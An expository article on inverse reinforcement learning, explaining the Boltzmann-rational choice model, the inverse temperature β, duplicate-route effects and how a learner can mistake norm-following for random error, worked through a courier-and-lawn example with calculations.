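# How inverse reinforcement learning can mistake norm-following for random error

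## Learning goals from behaviour, and why the models assume random error

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the program searches for behaviour that earns a high total. The reward function for chess can be as simple as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but nobody has such a simple rule for clearing a table or driving considerately. With IRL, researchers instead record someone doing the task well and look for a reward function that would explain that person's behaviour.

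The *demonstrator* is the person or agent whose behaviour is recorded. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir repeat a 1998 definition of the problem. The learner receives measurements of the demonstrator's behaviour over time and of what the demonstrator could sense, along with a model of the environment. It must return the reward function that the demonstrator is optimising. The model of the environment is usually a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming that the observed behaviour was optimal.

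Ramachandran and Amir argue that a reward function describes a task more compactly and transferably than the behaviour itself, since a learner that has it can plan afresh when the environment changes. Inverse reinforcement learning also works at scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application.

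The trouble is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every course of action optimal, so it is consistent with anything a demonstrator might do. Less trivially, take any function h that gives a number to each state, and change the reward for action a in state s to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[h(next state)] − h(s),

where γ is the discount on future rewards and E is the expected value. The agent collects h on arriving in a state and pays it back on leaving, so the best behaviour stays as it was. Change how actions lead to states, though, and the two rewards can recommend different things. Rawat and Rust add an unsettling case: a "reward" equal to the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and in general it is not the true reward. So a perfect fit proves little. To get any further the learner needs an assumption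 about how a reward turns into behaviour, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a behavioural model.

### The Boltzmann-rational model

The usual assumption is that people choose well but not perfectly. Under the *Boltzmann-rational model* the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its reward). The number β, the *inverse temperature*, is the assumed reliability of the demonstrator. With two options whose rewards differ by 1, the better one has probability 1/(1 + exp(−β)):

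| β | Odds on the better option | Better option chosen | Worse option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% | 5% |

As β approaches infinity, the probability of choosing the worse option approaches zero. For a given β, only the gap between rewards matters, so mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. With β = 1, a gap of 3 gives a 95% chance of choosing the better option, the same as a gap of 1 with β = 3, because the formula contains β and the reward only as a product. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that a demonstrator who is more or less random than the learner assumes looks exactly like one with a rescaled reward. A value of β is therefore meaningful only once the units of reward are fixed.

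(The vocabulary is a nuisance. Skalse and Abate call β itself the temperature. Ramachandran and Amir write α for it and call 1/α the temperature, which agrees with physics, where hot means disordered. High temperature here always means low β.)

Most behaviour is a sequence of choices, and the model extends to sequences in two ways. One applies the formula action by action, replacing the immediate reward with the total that the demonstrator can expect after taking that action and then acting optimally. The other treats a whole trajectory ξ as a single option:

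P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ))/Z.

R(ξ) is the total reward along the trajectory, and Z is the sum of exp(βR) over all available trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This simple form applies only to deterministic environments. If outcomes depend partly on chance, the formula must also include the transition probabilities.

The two versions can assign different probabilities to the same path. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first step. The trajectory version gives each path a probability of one third, while the action-by-action version gives 50% to the path with its own first step and 25% to each of the others. The action-by-action probabilities also change for the journey from B back to A.

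The trajectory version also behaves oddly when an option has near-copies. Each copy adds to Z, which lowers the probability of every other option. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this on people choosing routes round an obstacle on a grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw the same grid with two more routes on the right, both similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann-rational model predicted that the left share would fall to 23%, but 41% went left.

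### Where the model came from, and what it replaced

The formula is older than IRL. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a choice axiom under which each option has a positive desirability, and the probability that a person picks an option is its share of the total desirability. If desirability is the exponential of reward, this gives the Boltzmann-rational model, as Bobu and colleagues set out. In economics, Daniel McFadden reached the same formula in his 1973 work on discrete choice, which John Rust extended to sequences of choices in 1987.

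Ramachandran and Amir brought a model of random error into IRL as the likelihood in a Bayesian calculation. The learner starts with a prior probability for each reward function, multiplies it by the probability of the observed actions under that reward, and ends with a distribution over rewards instead of a single one. Like earlier methods, theirs assumes that the demonstrator is trying to maximise reward, but it allows for mistakes.

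A year later, Ziebart and colleagues took a different approach, describing each route by its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and requiring the model to match the average features of the demonstrated routes. Many probability distributions meet this requirement, so they chose the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no preference beyond those needed to match the averages. This distribution has the exponential form above. Their data came from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers and covered more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. On trips held back for testing, the model's most probable route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a prediction based on travel time alone.

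Both papers respond to a weakness in assuming perfect choice. Under that assumption, any reward that makes an observed action second-best has probability zero, and no later evidence can raise it. Suppose a driver who wants to save time takes the faster of two roads nineteen times and misses the turning once. The learner would rule out a preference for either road, including the true preference for the faster one, and conclude that the driver is indifferent. If the learner instead allows for random error, with β = 3 and a reward gap of 1 between the roads, the record has a probability of about 0.019 if the driver prefers the faster road and about one in a million if the driver is indifferent. The record is therefore roughly 20,000 times more probable under the true reward, even with the missed turning.

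In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues prove that, in general, the likelihood of the true reward after a suboptimal choice falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Perfect optimality is the limit as β goes to infinity.

Nearly twenty years later, the model is still the default. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, call it the standard model of human decision-making. It also underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of a language model's answers and a program fits a reward to their choices. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods still require the designer to supply β. Ghosal and colleagues found that earlier work often left β at 1 or chose it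 by rule of thumb.

By tolerating slips, the model gained a single explanation for any behaviour the reward fails to cover. Horter and colleagues point out that when β is fixed, every deviation counts as uniform random noise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people deviate systematically and act on reasons that a bare preference does not capture. Ziebart and colleagues had themselves noticed that behaviour can look imperfect merely because the planner represents only part of what matters to the demonstrator.

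Economists read the same formula as describing people who make no errors. Rawat and Rust explain that each option has a reward the observer can compute and a further component that only the person sees. The person always picks the option with the best total. If the hidden components follow a certain distribution (the Gumbel, with scale 1/β), the choices look Boltzmann-rational to the observer. What looks like noise is then the effect of reasons the observer can't see. But the standard version draws the hidden components afresh at each choice, largely to keep the computation manageable, and some reasons persist from one choice to the next. A rule against walking on the grass, for example, gives a person the same reason to stay off it every day.

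### Norms, tastes and obstacles

A *norm* here is a rule, shared within a group, that forbids or requires some behaviour, whether or not that behaviour helps with the task. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) defines a norm as a function that takes an agent's history of states and actions and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. In the paper's simulated orchard, one norm forbids taking apples from another agent's territory, and another requires cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted. Each agent also has its own reward for eating apples, which is separate from the norms.

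The agent's own reward is the *task reward*, which scores how well it does the task, ignoring norms. A *departure* is a choice that is worse for the task than another available choice. The *cost of compliance*, Δ, is the task reward the agent gives up by respecting a norm on one occasion. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan model *soft norms* by subtracting a finite penalty c from the agent's reward for each violation, so a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. An agent that follows a *hard norm* never breaks it. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) represents hard constraints by removing the forbidden actions from the agent's available actions, which also removes the forbidden trajectories from Z.

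Tastes are harder to tell from norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning. Nearly everyone does it, but it is not a social norm, because people would do it whether or not they expected others to. The entry describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which a preference for following a norm, unlike a taste, depends on believing that others follow it and think it ought to be followed.

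Norms also differ from obstacles in that they concern actions people can control. Scobee and Sastry mention a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates beyond 4 m/s² because of its engine. Their method treats both as constraints, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict that car on that road. But a bigger engine would remove the limit on acceleration while the speed limit stayed in force.

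### The courier and the lawn

Suppose a courier delivers parcels on foot, and the direct route for one delivery crosses a lawn. Crossing the lawn has a task reward of 0 and walking round it has a task reward of −1, a difference of Δ = 1. People in this neighbourhood keep off the grass, so the courier always walks round. The learner has a map, the walking times and a record of the courier's routes, but it is not told that people keep off the grass.

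One reading is *error*, meaning that the courier wants to arrive soon but chose badly. With β = 1, the model assigns a detour a probability of 27%, so one detour is unsurprising. With β = 3, the probability is 5%. (If the map lists three nearly identical routes across the grass, the 27% drops to 11%, an effect that Bobu and colleagues examined.) The learner still models the courier as caring about time and treats the detour as noise.

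The learner can instead keep assuming that the courier is competent and change the reward. It could add a bonus of more than 1 for the extra distance, as if the courier liked long walks, which would make the detour the better option. This is a *false preference*, a taste wrongly attributed to the demonstrator to explain norm-following.

The remaining explanation is that the courier follows a *norm*. If the norm is hard, crossing is not an option and the courier walks round every time. If it is soft, crossing scores −c, and the probability of walking round is 1/(1 + exp(−β(c − Δ))). At β = 1, a penalty of 3 gives 88% and a penalty of 0.5 gives 38%, so a courier influenced by a weak norm can still cross more often than not.

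A dislike of the feel of grass, if its size is also c, yields the same percentages as the soft norm at every β, so the percentages from this one lawn can't distinguish the two. The norm and the dislike would lead to different behaviour in a park where everybody sits on the grass, or in the year the neighbours all start cutting across.

If a learner can consider more than one of these readings, it scores each by how probable it makes the record, weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. Methods of *constraint inference*, which usually take the task reward as known and search for forbidden states or actions, include the norm among the candidates. A learner whose hypothesis space contains only rewards for time and distance can never infer the norm, no matter how many times it observes the courier walking round.

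## How a norm and an error compete to explain the same detour

Suppose the learner has narrowed the explanations for the courier's record down to two, error and a norm. A detour has a different probability under each, so every delivery past the lawn provides some evidence about which is right. The *evidence for a norm* is the logarithm of how many times more probable the observed behaviour is with the norm than without it. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and one nat multiplies the odds on the norm by about 2.7. The total evidence is the sum of the evidence from each delivery.

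We assume for now that the learner knows β. Estimating β from the same behaviour creates further problems, which we discuss next. The numbers for the courier below are worked examples computed from the formulas, not findings from the literature.

Without a norm, the probability of a detour is 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)). With a soft norm of penalty c, it is 1/(1 + exp(−β(c − Δ))).

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, build soft norms the same way, by subtracting a penalty from a task reward that the learner already knows. Dividing the second probability by the first and taking the logarithm gives the evidence from one detour:

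ln[(1 + exp(βΔ)) / (1 + exp(−β(c − Δ)))].

The algebra simplifies when the penalty is twice the cost of compliance, c = 2Δ. The denominator is then 1 + exp(−βΔ). Since 1 + exp(x) equals exp(x) × (1 + exp(−x)), the ratio reduces to exp(βΔ), and each detour adds exactly βΔ nats of evidence for the norm. Each crossing subtracts the same amount, so the learner only has to track the number of detours minus the number of crossings.

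With other penalties, the gain from a detour and the loss from a crossing still add up to βc, but they are no longer equal. With β = 1 and Δ = 1:

| Penalty c | Detours if the norm holds | Evidence from a detour | Evidence from a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | +0.34 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 73% | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 98% | +1.30 | −3.70 |
| Hard norm | 100% | +1.31 | Norm refuted |

Each further detour supports a stricter norm only slightly more than a looser one, while a crossing counts heavily against the stricter norm. In the extreme case, a hard norm assigns probability 1 to a detour and 0 to a crossing. Each detour therefore provides ln(1 + exp(βΔ)) nats of evidence for the hard norm over random error, but a single crossing rules it out.

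The hard-norm formula generalises to any environment with predictable outcomes. In Scobee and Sastry's likelihood, a constraint removes some trajectories and redistributes their probability among the rest. If the removed trajectories had total probability p under the unconstrained model, each demonstration that respects the constraint adds −ln(1 − p) nats of evidence for it. For the courier at β = 1, p is 0.73, which gives the 1.31 in the table. Scobee and Sastry's method requires every demonstration to comply, which they list as a limitation.

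A learner that considers only hard norms would have to reject a norm after a single violation, which is a serious problem if people can break rules by accident. In the grid on which Glazier and colleagues tested their method, a random action replaces the chosen one 10% of the time, so an agent can end up on a forbidden square without choosing to. Their penalty of 50 for breaking a norm is 12.5 times the penalty of 4 for an ordinary move. This makes the norm nearly hard for an agent choosing deliberately, but a violation doesn't reduce the norm's likelihood to zero.

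Failed attempts to comply can also weaken the evidence for a soft norm. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulated orchard, the learner observed agents following five norms, one of which obliged farmers to pay their cleaner in apples. Farmers had to run after the cleaner to pay, and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's average belief in that norm was only 0.4. It often inferred that the norm didn't exist because the norm was hard to fulfil.

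### How many detours it takes

A learner should start with less than even odds on a norm, because most of the many things the courier has never done are not forbidden. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the learner may forbid any combination of actions and has no prior preference among these combinations, the best-scoring answer is to forbid everything the demonstrations don't contain. Suppose, then, that the prior odds on a norm about this lawn are 1 to 100. The evidence for the norm must exceed ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, before the norm becomes more probable than not.

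With Δ = 1 and a soft norm of penalty 2, the number of detours needed depends heavily on β:

| β | Evidence per detour, soft norm | Detours needed, soft norm | Average deliveries needed if the soft norm is real | Detours needed, hard norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 47 | about 940 | 7 |

The third column assumes an unbroken run of detours, but a courier who follows the soft norm also acts with some randomness and sometimes crosses. At β = 1 this courier crosses on 27% of deliveries, so it takes about eleven deliveries on average for detours to outnumber crossings by five. At β = 0.1 the courier crosses on 48% of deliveries, and it takes about 940 deliveries on average for detours to outnumber crossings by 47.

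Suppose instead that the courier does make 47 detours in a row and the learner assumes β = 0.1. The evidence now favours the soft norm, but both explanations fit the run poorly. Someone choosing nearly at random would almost never take the same route 47 times running, with or without a mild aversion to crossing. The soft norm gives the run a probability of about 7 in 100 trillion, and the error reading gives it a probability 110 times smaller. The log ratio only compares the two explanations, so it doesn't show that both are poor. A hard norm predicts the run with certainty, and a learner that gave it the same prior odds would have preferred it to error after seven detours.

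Even odds are also weak grounds for acting on a norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan counted a norm as learned once its probability reached 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. Reaching those odds from even odds takes another 2.9 nats of evidence. Under the soft norm, the courier must make 3 detours to reach them at β = 3, 8 at β = 1 and 76 at β = 0.1.

All of this evidence is against error. A private dislike of grass with the same penalty c would collect exactly as much of it.

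### Why cheap norms leave faint traces

β and Δ enter these formulas as a product, so the row for β = 0.1 also describes a demonstrator with β = 1 and a norm that costs a tenth as much to respect (with a penalty that is also a tenth as large). This is an awkward result for anyone hoping to learn manners from demonstrations. Letting people out of a lift before getting in costs a second or two. If the penalty for barging in is small as well, the learner needs 47 polite acts to reach even odds, even though nothing about the demonstrator is especially random.

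The evidence from a detour depends on the penalty for breaking the norm as well as the cost of following it, Δ. With β = 1 and Δ = 0.1, raising the penalty from 0.2 to 2 increases the evidence from 0.1 to 0.6 nats per detour, so eight detours are enough. Raising it further adds little, because no explanation can give a detour a probability above 1. The evidence from one detour therefore can't exceed ln(1 + exp(βΔ)), the value for a hard norm. At β = 1, this limit is 3.05 nats for Δ = 3, 1.31 for Δ = 1 and 0.74 for Δ = 0.1.

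When the permitted and forbidden routes are equally good, each observation yields at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of evidence for the norm. If error explained the choice, it would be a coin toss, so a run of identical choices is still informative. The evidence disappears only when the norm forbids something the demonstrator would avoid anyway. If the permitted route is already better by 3, each sighting of it yields at most 0.05 nats, and it takes 95 of them to overcome the prior. Scobee and Sastry's simulated agents had to travel from the bottom-left to the bottom-right corner of a 9-by-9 grid under several constraints, one of which forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. From 100 demonstrations, the method recovered other constraints but not that one, because an agent heading right along the bottom of a grid would hardly ever move up and left anyway.

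Soft norms that require a larger sacrifice are not always easier to detect, though, because people break them more often. With β = 1 and a fixed penalty of 2, a courier who follows the norm provides an average of 0.34 nats of evidence for it per delivery when the detour lowers reward by 0.1, 0.46 when it lowers reward by 1, and 0.27 when it lowers reward by 3. In the last case, each detour is strong evidence, at 1.7 nats, but the courier makes one on only 27% of deliveries. Deliveries are most informative when the loss from the detour is large enough to notice but well below the penalty for breaking the norm. A norm that seldom applies also gives the learner few chances to detect it.

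### Twenty ways round the lawn

The example so far has had one route across and one route around. Real maps have many routes, and in a model that treats each trajectory as an option, the number of routes changes the evidence for a norm or an error.

Suppose there is one shortcut with reward 0 and twenty possible detours, each with reward −1. At β = 1, the shortcut has weight 1 and each detour has weight exp(−1), or about 0.37. The detours have a total weight of 7.4, so the model gives them 88% of the probability even without a norm, compared with 27% when only one detour was possible. A hard norm can only raise that probability from 88% to 100%, so each observed detour supports the norm by 0.13 nats instead of 1.31. With prior odds of 1 to 100, it takes 37 observed detours instead of 4 to make the norm more likely than not.

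In general, with m equally good detours, each observed detour supports a hard norm by

ln(1 + exp(βΔ)/m).

Having m detours has the same effect as having one and raising its reward by ln(m)/β. With m = 20 and β = 1, the increase is 3.0, so a detour whose reward is 1 lower than that of crossing the grass is treated as if its reward were 2 higher. To the learner, the person seems to lose nothing by staying off the grass. A higher β helps, but at β = 3 the increase is still 1.0, so the learner expects the person to take a detour half the time.

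A crossing counts against a soft norm much more than a detour counts for it. With a penalty of 2 and twenty detours at β = 1, a detour adds 0.11 nats of evidence for the norm and a crossing removes 1.89. If the courier respected the norm seventeen times and cut across once when late, the learner would assign the norm a slightly lower probability than it did before any observations.

The learner can also make the opposite mistake and infer a norm that doesn't exist. If the map has one detour and twenty slightly different lines across the grass, the error model makes the detour very improbable, and a single observed detour supports a hard norm by 4.0 nats. Two detours would then be enough for the learner to infer a norm, only because the map shows the lawn in fine detail. Whether the learner misses a real norm or infers a false one can thus depend on how finely the map divides each side.

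This happens because the formula treats every trajectory as a separate alternative. In the economists' reading, the model draws the hidden merits of each route independently, so twenty detours get twenty draws, and the best of them often beats the shortcut. Independent draws would be reasonable if the detours ran along twenty different streets, some shady, some with a bakery. They make no sense when the detours differ only in which paving stones the courier steps on, because whatever the courier likes about one detour is equally true of the rest.

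Choice theorists call the underlying assumption *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, meaning that the relative odds of two options don't depend on what else is available. In its best-known counterexample, travellers choose between a car and a red bus. Adding an otherwise identical blue bus should only split the bus passengers, but under the formula it also takes passengers from the car. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives a version in which a language model chooses among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The paraphrases together get 91% of the probability, leaving 9% for the one distinct answer.

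Transport researchers encountered this problem long ago because routes through a road network overlap heavily. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) show in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that a standard family of route-choice models uses the same recursive calculation as maximum entropy IRL, so maximum entropy IRL has the same problem. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) describes one remedy, the *path-size* correction, in which the modeller adds a term to each route's score to account for its overlap with other routes. In the simplest case, twenty routes that overlap completely each lose ln 20 from their scores, so together they have the same weight as one route.

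Modelling the courier's choice step by step does not reliably solve the problem. If the model assumes that the courier will follow the best available route after the first turn, it compares only the best crossing with the best detour, and the probability of turning away from the lawn stays at 27%. But in the recursion that Tran and colleagues describe, a turn's value depends on all the routes beyond it, weighted by how good they are. Twenty routes beyond the turn add 3.0 to its value at β = 1, which raises the probability back to 88%.

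Duplicates also distort rewards learned from people's comparisons of AI answers, even though each comparison involves only two options. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that, under idealised conditions, the usual fitting method ranks answers by how often they beat a randomly drawn rival. Copying an answer changes which rivals are likely to be drawn. A proof in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) uses three answers and three groups of people who disagree about them. The first answer has the highest average win rate, at 54%, and the second has 50%. When an exact copy of the third is added and everyone's preferences stay the same, the second takes the lead with 55% and the first drops to 51%.

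### Counting similar routes together

Bobu and colleagues respond to the problem with a model they call LESS, which divides the weight of each trajectory by the amount of company it has:

weight of ξ = exp(βR(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′).

Here s measures how similar two trajectories are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and the sum runs over all available trajectories, including ξ itself. The probability of a trajectory is its share of the total weight. A trajectory with no near neighbours keeps its full weight, while each of twenty identical copies keeps a twentieth of its weight.

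If we apply this to the lawn and treat the detours as identical to each other and unrelated to the shortcut, their combined weight falls from 7.4 to 0.37. Without the norm, the probability of a detour returns to 27%, so one detour again supports a hard norm by 1.31 nats. If each pair of detours has a similarity of only 0.5, the probability is 41% and the evidence is 0.89 nats.

The main test was the obstacle experiment described earlier, in which 41% of people still went left after the researchers added near-copies on the right. LESS predicted 47.5%, which was off by 6.5 percentage points, while the Boltzmann-rational model was off by 18. The observed share lies between the two predictions, so people may not treat near-copies as a single option either, although a 6.5-point gap is weak evidence for this.

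Bobu and colleagues then tested how the correction affects inference. In simulations where they knew the true reward, LESS recovered it more accurately than the standard model. The standard model learned too little from demonstrations in regions crowded with similar paths and too much from those in sparse regions, which matches the two errors on the lawn. They also used LESS to teach a robot arm from twelve people's demonstrations. Those results were more mixed, and LESS was less robust when they pooled the demonstrations from all twelve people.

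Nobody in these experiments was following a norm, so their relevance to norms rests on the arithmetic and on what the designer counts as similar. The nested logit model, an older remedy that Pitis recommends, requires a similar choice, because somebody must first sort the options into groups. If the similarity measure looks only at the shape of a path, a line just inside the edge of the lawn and a line just outside it are near-copies, although the norm permits only one of them. In the extreme case, where the measure treats all twenty-one routes as identical, every weight shrinks by the same factor and the detours are back at 88%. To restore the evidence for the norm, the measure has to distinguish grass from pavement, which is hard to arrange when the designer doesn't yet know that the grass matters.

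## When the assumed reliability is wrong or is estimated from the same behaviour

Every figure in the last section assumed that the learner knows the courier's reliability, β. In practice, standard methods either fix β in advance or estimate it together with the reward, according to *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). The two approaches go wrong in different ways.

### How a choice of units becomes an error rate

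Only the product of β and the reward affects behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that researchers cannot identify β without a calibration reward, meaning a task on which they already know what the person is trying to maximise. Leaving β out of the formula amounts to setting it to 1, so the units of the reward then determine how error-prone the person is assumed to be.

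Constraint inference is especially exposed to this, because it usually takes the task reward as given, units included. Suppose the detour round the lawn takes the courier one extra minute. Three programmers all leave β at 1 but measure time differently:

| Unit of time in the reward | Δ | Probability of a detour by error | Evidence for a hard norm from one detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 0.017 | 49.6% | 0.70 nats |
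| Minutes | 1 | 27% | 1.31 nats |
| Seconds | 60 | about 1 in 10²⁶ | 60 nats |

If the prior odds on a norm are 1 to 100, the first learner needs seven detours before the norm becomes more likely than not, the second four, and the third one, though none of the programmers meant to make an assumption about the courier's reliability.

The same survey describes an alternative error model that limits the damage, in which the person follows the Boltzmann-rational model 90% of the time and otherwise chooses completely at random. With two options, even the worst mistake then has a probability of at least 5%, so one detour contributes at most 3.0 nats. For the third programmer's learner, this reduces the detour's contribution from 60 nats to 3.0. It doesn't help the first programmer, who has already assumed that the courier chooses at random.

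### Assuming too much reliability, or too little

Ghosal and colleagues measured how a wrong β affects reward inference. They simulated people of varying reliability moving through grids whose coloured squares carried rewards. One learner always assumed β = 1, and another was given the true value. A third first estimated β from each person's behaviour as they pursued four known rewards, five times each. All three then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward. The researchers scored each learner by the true reward lost by acting on the reward it inferred.

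When the simulated people chose very badly, so that β = 1 overestimated their reliability, the first learner did much worse than the other two, which performed almost equally. When β = 1 underestimated their reliability, the error did little harm.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the asymmetry with short proofs. If the person always picks the best option, the true reward is among the best-fitting rewards whatever β the learner assumes. A learner that guesses β too low is less confident than it could be, but it isn't misled. Guessing too high does mislead the learner, because each of the person's slips then counts heavily against the true reward.

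*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar test from August 2026. The test paired demonstrators at four levels of reliability, from random to optimal, with every assumed level. When data were scarce, the learner performed best with the assumed reliability set below the demonstrator's true level. Overall, slightly underestimating reliability was safer than overestimating it.

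Both papers therefore advise assuming a low reliability when in doubt. This suits their experiments, where every departure from the best action was an error, but it is less attractive if some departures are the only evidence of a norm. For the soft norm of the last section, with a penalty of 2, a learner that assumes β = 0.1 needs 47 detours, while one that assumes β = 3 needs two.

Guessing β too high can make the learner infer norms that don't exist. Suppose a courier with a true β of 1, in a town with no norms about grass, passes each of a hundred lawns twice. The courier will go round about seven of them both times by chance. A learner that assumes β = 3 has 6.0 nats of evidence for a soft norm at each of those seven, enough to overturn prior odds of 1 to 100, so it infers seven norms. With the correct β, it would have 2.0 nats at each and infer none.

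Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Some were short-sighted, some cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about their luck. Estimating β improved the inferred reward for the first two groups but not for the third. The best-fitting β for an optimist varied considerably between rewards, so a value estimated on one task could be wrong for another. The Boltzmann-rational model could closely reproduce the behaviour of extremely short-sighted people, but it did so about equally well with many different rewards, so the learner could not identify the true one.

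Norm-following should cause the same kind of problem as the optimist does. A competent courier looks faultless on streets without lawns, so the fitted β is very high. On a route full of lawns, the same courier appears to make frequent mistakes, so the fitted β is lower. A β fitted on one route therefore doesn't describe the courier's reliability on the other.

In a small human study, seven participants gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls. Estimating β from four reward functions gave better results on the fifth than using the default of 1. When participants only had to compare two trajectories, they chose nearly optimally and the estimate mattered much less. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration depends on getting people to pursue a reward chosen by the researcher, which may be difficult outside a laboratory. Without this calibration, the learner has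 to estimate β from the same behaviour it uses to infer the reward.

### Estimating β and the norm together

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) puts a prior on the inverse temperature and uses random sampling to infer it together with the reward. In the courier example, estimating both can remove most of the evidence for a norm.

Suppose the record consists of only four detours round the lawn, with Δ = 1. A hard norm predicts all four with certainty. If the learner fixes β at 3, each detour has a probability of 4.7% without the norm, and the four together provide 12.2 nats of evidence for it. If the learner instead estimates β from the same record, the norm-free explanation fits best at β = 0, which means the courier picks each route with equal probability. Four detours in a row then have a probability of 1 in 16, and the evidence for the norm falls to 2.8 nats. With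 prior odds of 1 to 100, that isn't enough to make the norm probable.

We can add sixteen choices from elsewhere in town, where no norm applies and the slower route again has a reward 1 lower. The courier takes the faster route every time. Without a norm, a single β must fit all twenty choices, sixteen good and four bad. The best fit is an error rate of 20%, which corresponds to β = ln 4, or about 1.39, and gives the whole record a probability of 0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴, or about 1 in 22,000. If there is a hard norm, the courier has made no mistakes, so β can rise without limit and the probability of the record approaches 1. The log-likelihood is then 10.0 nats higher with the norm than without it.

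Most of that lead comes from where the supposed errors fall. At an error rate of 20%, the probability of four errors in twenty choices is 22%, which accounts for only 1.5 nats. But four errors can be placed among twenty choices in 4,845 ways, all equally likely under the norm-free explanation. Only one of those ways puts all four at the lawn, which accounts for the other 8.5 nats.

Detours alone can't tell a norm-follower from someone who chooses at random. Competence elsewhere is what rules out error, even though the sixteen good choices have nothing to do with grass. They do the work of a calibration task, on the assumption that the researcher knows what the courier wants in the rest of town and that no norm applies there. (If the learner can't consider a norm at all, a surprisingly low fitted β is one sign that something is missing.)

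The norm's lead also depends on how much was at stake in the other sixteen choices. If the slower route took three minutes longer in each of them, the lead would fall to 6.0 nats, because even a fairly careless person gets decisions right when that much time is at stake. If it took only twenty seconds longer, the lead would rise to 13.7 nats, because someone who reliably saves twenty seconds is unlikely to waste a minute four times by accident.

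### What a prior on β changes

The leads of 2.8 and 10.0 nats come from giving each explanation the β that best fits the record, so they aren't quite evidence in the sense of the last section. To calculate that evidence, the learner needs a prior on β and must average the probability of the record over that prior under each explanation.

Comparing two learners with different priors shows how much this matters. The first assigns 90% probability to β = 3 and 10% to β = 0, which means choosing at random. The second treats every accuracy from 50% to 100% as equally likely, where accuracy is the chance of choosing the better option when the gap is 1.

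| Treatment of β | Lead of the norm: four detours only | Lead of the norm: with sixteen good choices added |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 3 | 12.2 nats | 12.2 nats |
| Best fit under each explanation | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| 90% on β = 3, 10% on β = 0 | 5.1 | 12.1 |
| All accuracies from 50% to 100% equally likely | 4.4 | 8.7 |

In the third row, a 10% prior probability of random behaviour (β = 0) reduces the evidence from 12.2 nats to 5.1 when the learner sees only the detours. If the learner gives β = 0 any prior probability w, n detours can't provide more than n ln 2 + ln(1/w) nats, however strongly it believes the courier is competent. When the learner also sees the sixteen good choices, random behaviour becomes very improbable and the evidence returns to nearly 12.2 nats.

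With the broad prior in the last row, the learner reaches 4.4 nats after four detours, just short of the 4.6 it needs. When the extra choices are included, the broad prior gives a lower figure than the best fit does, because the norm explanation is also averaged over values of β that predict the sixteen choices poorly.

All of these treatments assume that β can't be negative. A person with a negative β reliably picks the worse option, and as β falls towards minus infinity, four detours become certain without any norm. The lead in the second row would then be zero for the detours alone, though including the sixteen good choices would restore all 10.0 nats. A negative β with a reward for speed predicts the same choices as a positive β with a reward for long walks, so the false preference for long walks reappears as an irrational tendency to choose the slower route despite valuing speed. Armstrong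 and Mindermann proved a more general version of this problem in 2018. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) summarises their result as showing that a learner can't recover both the reward and the behavioural model from a single data set just by preferring the simplest combination.

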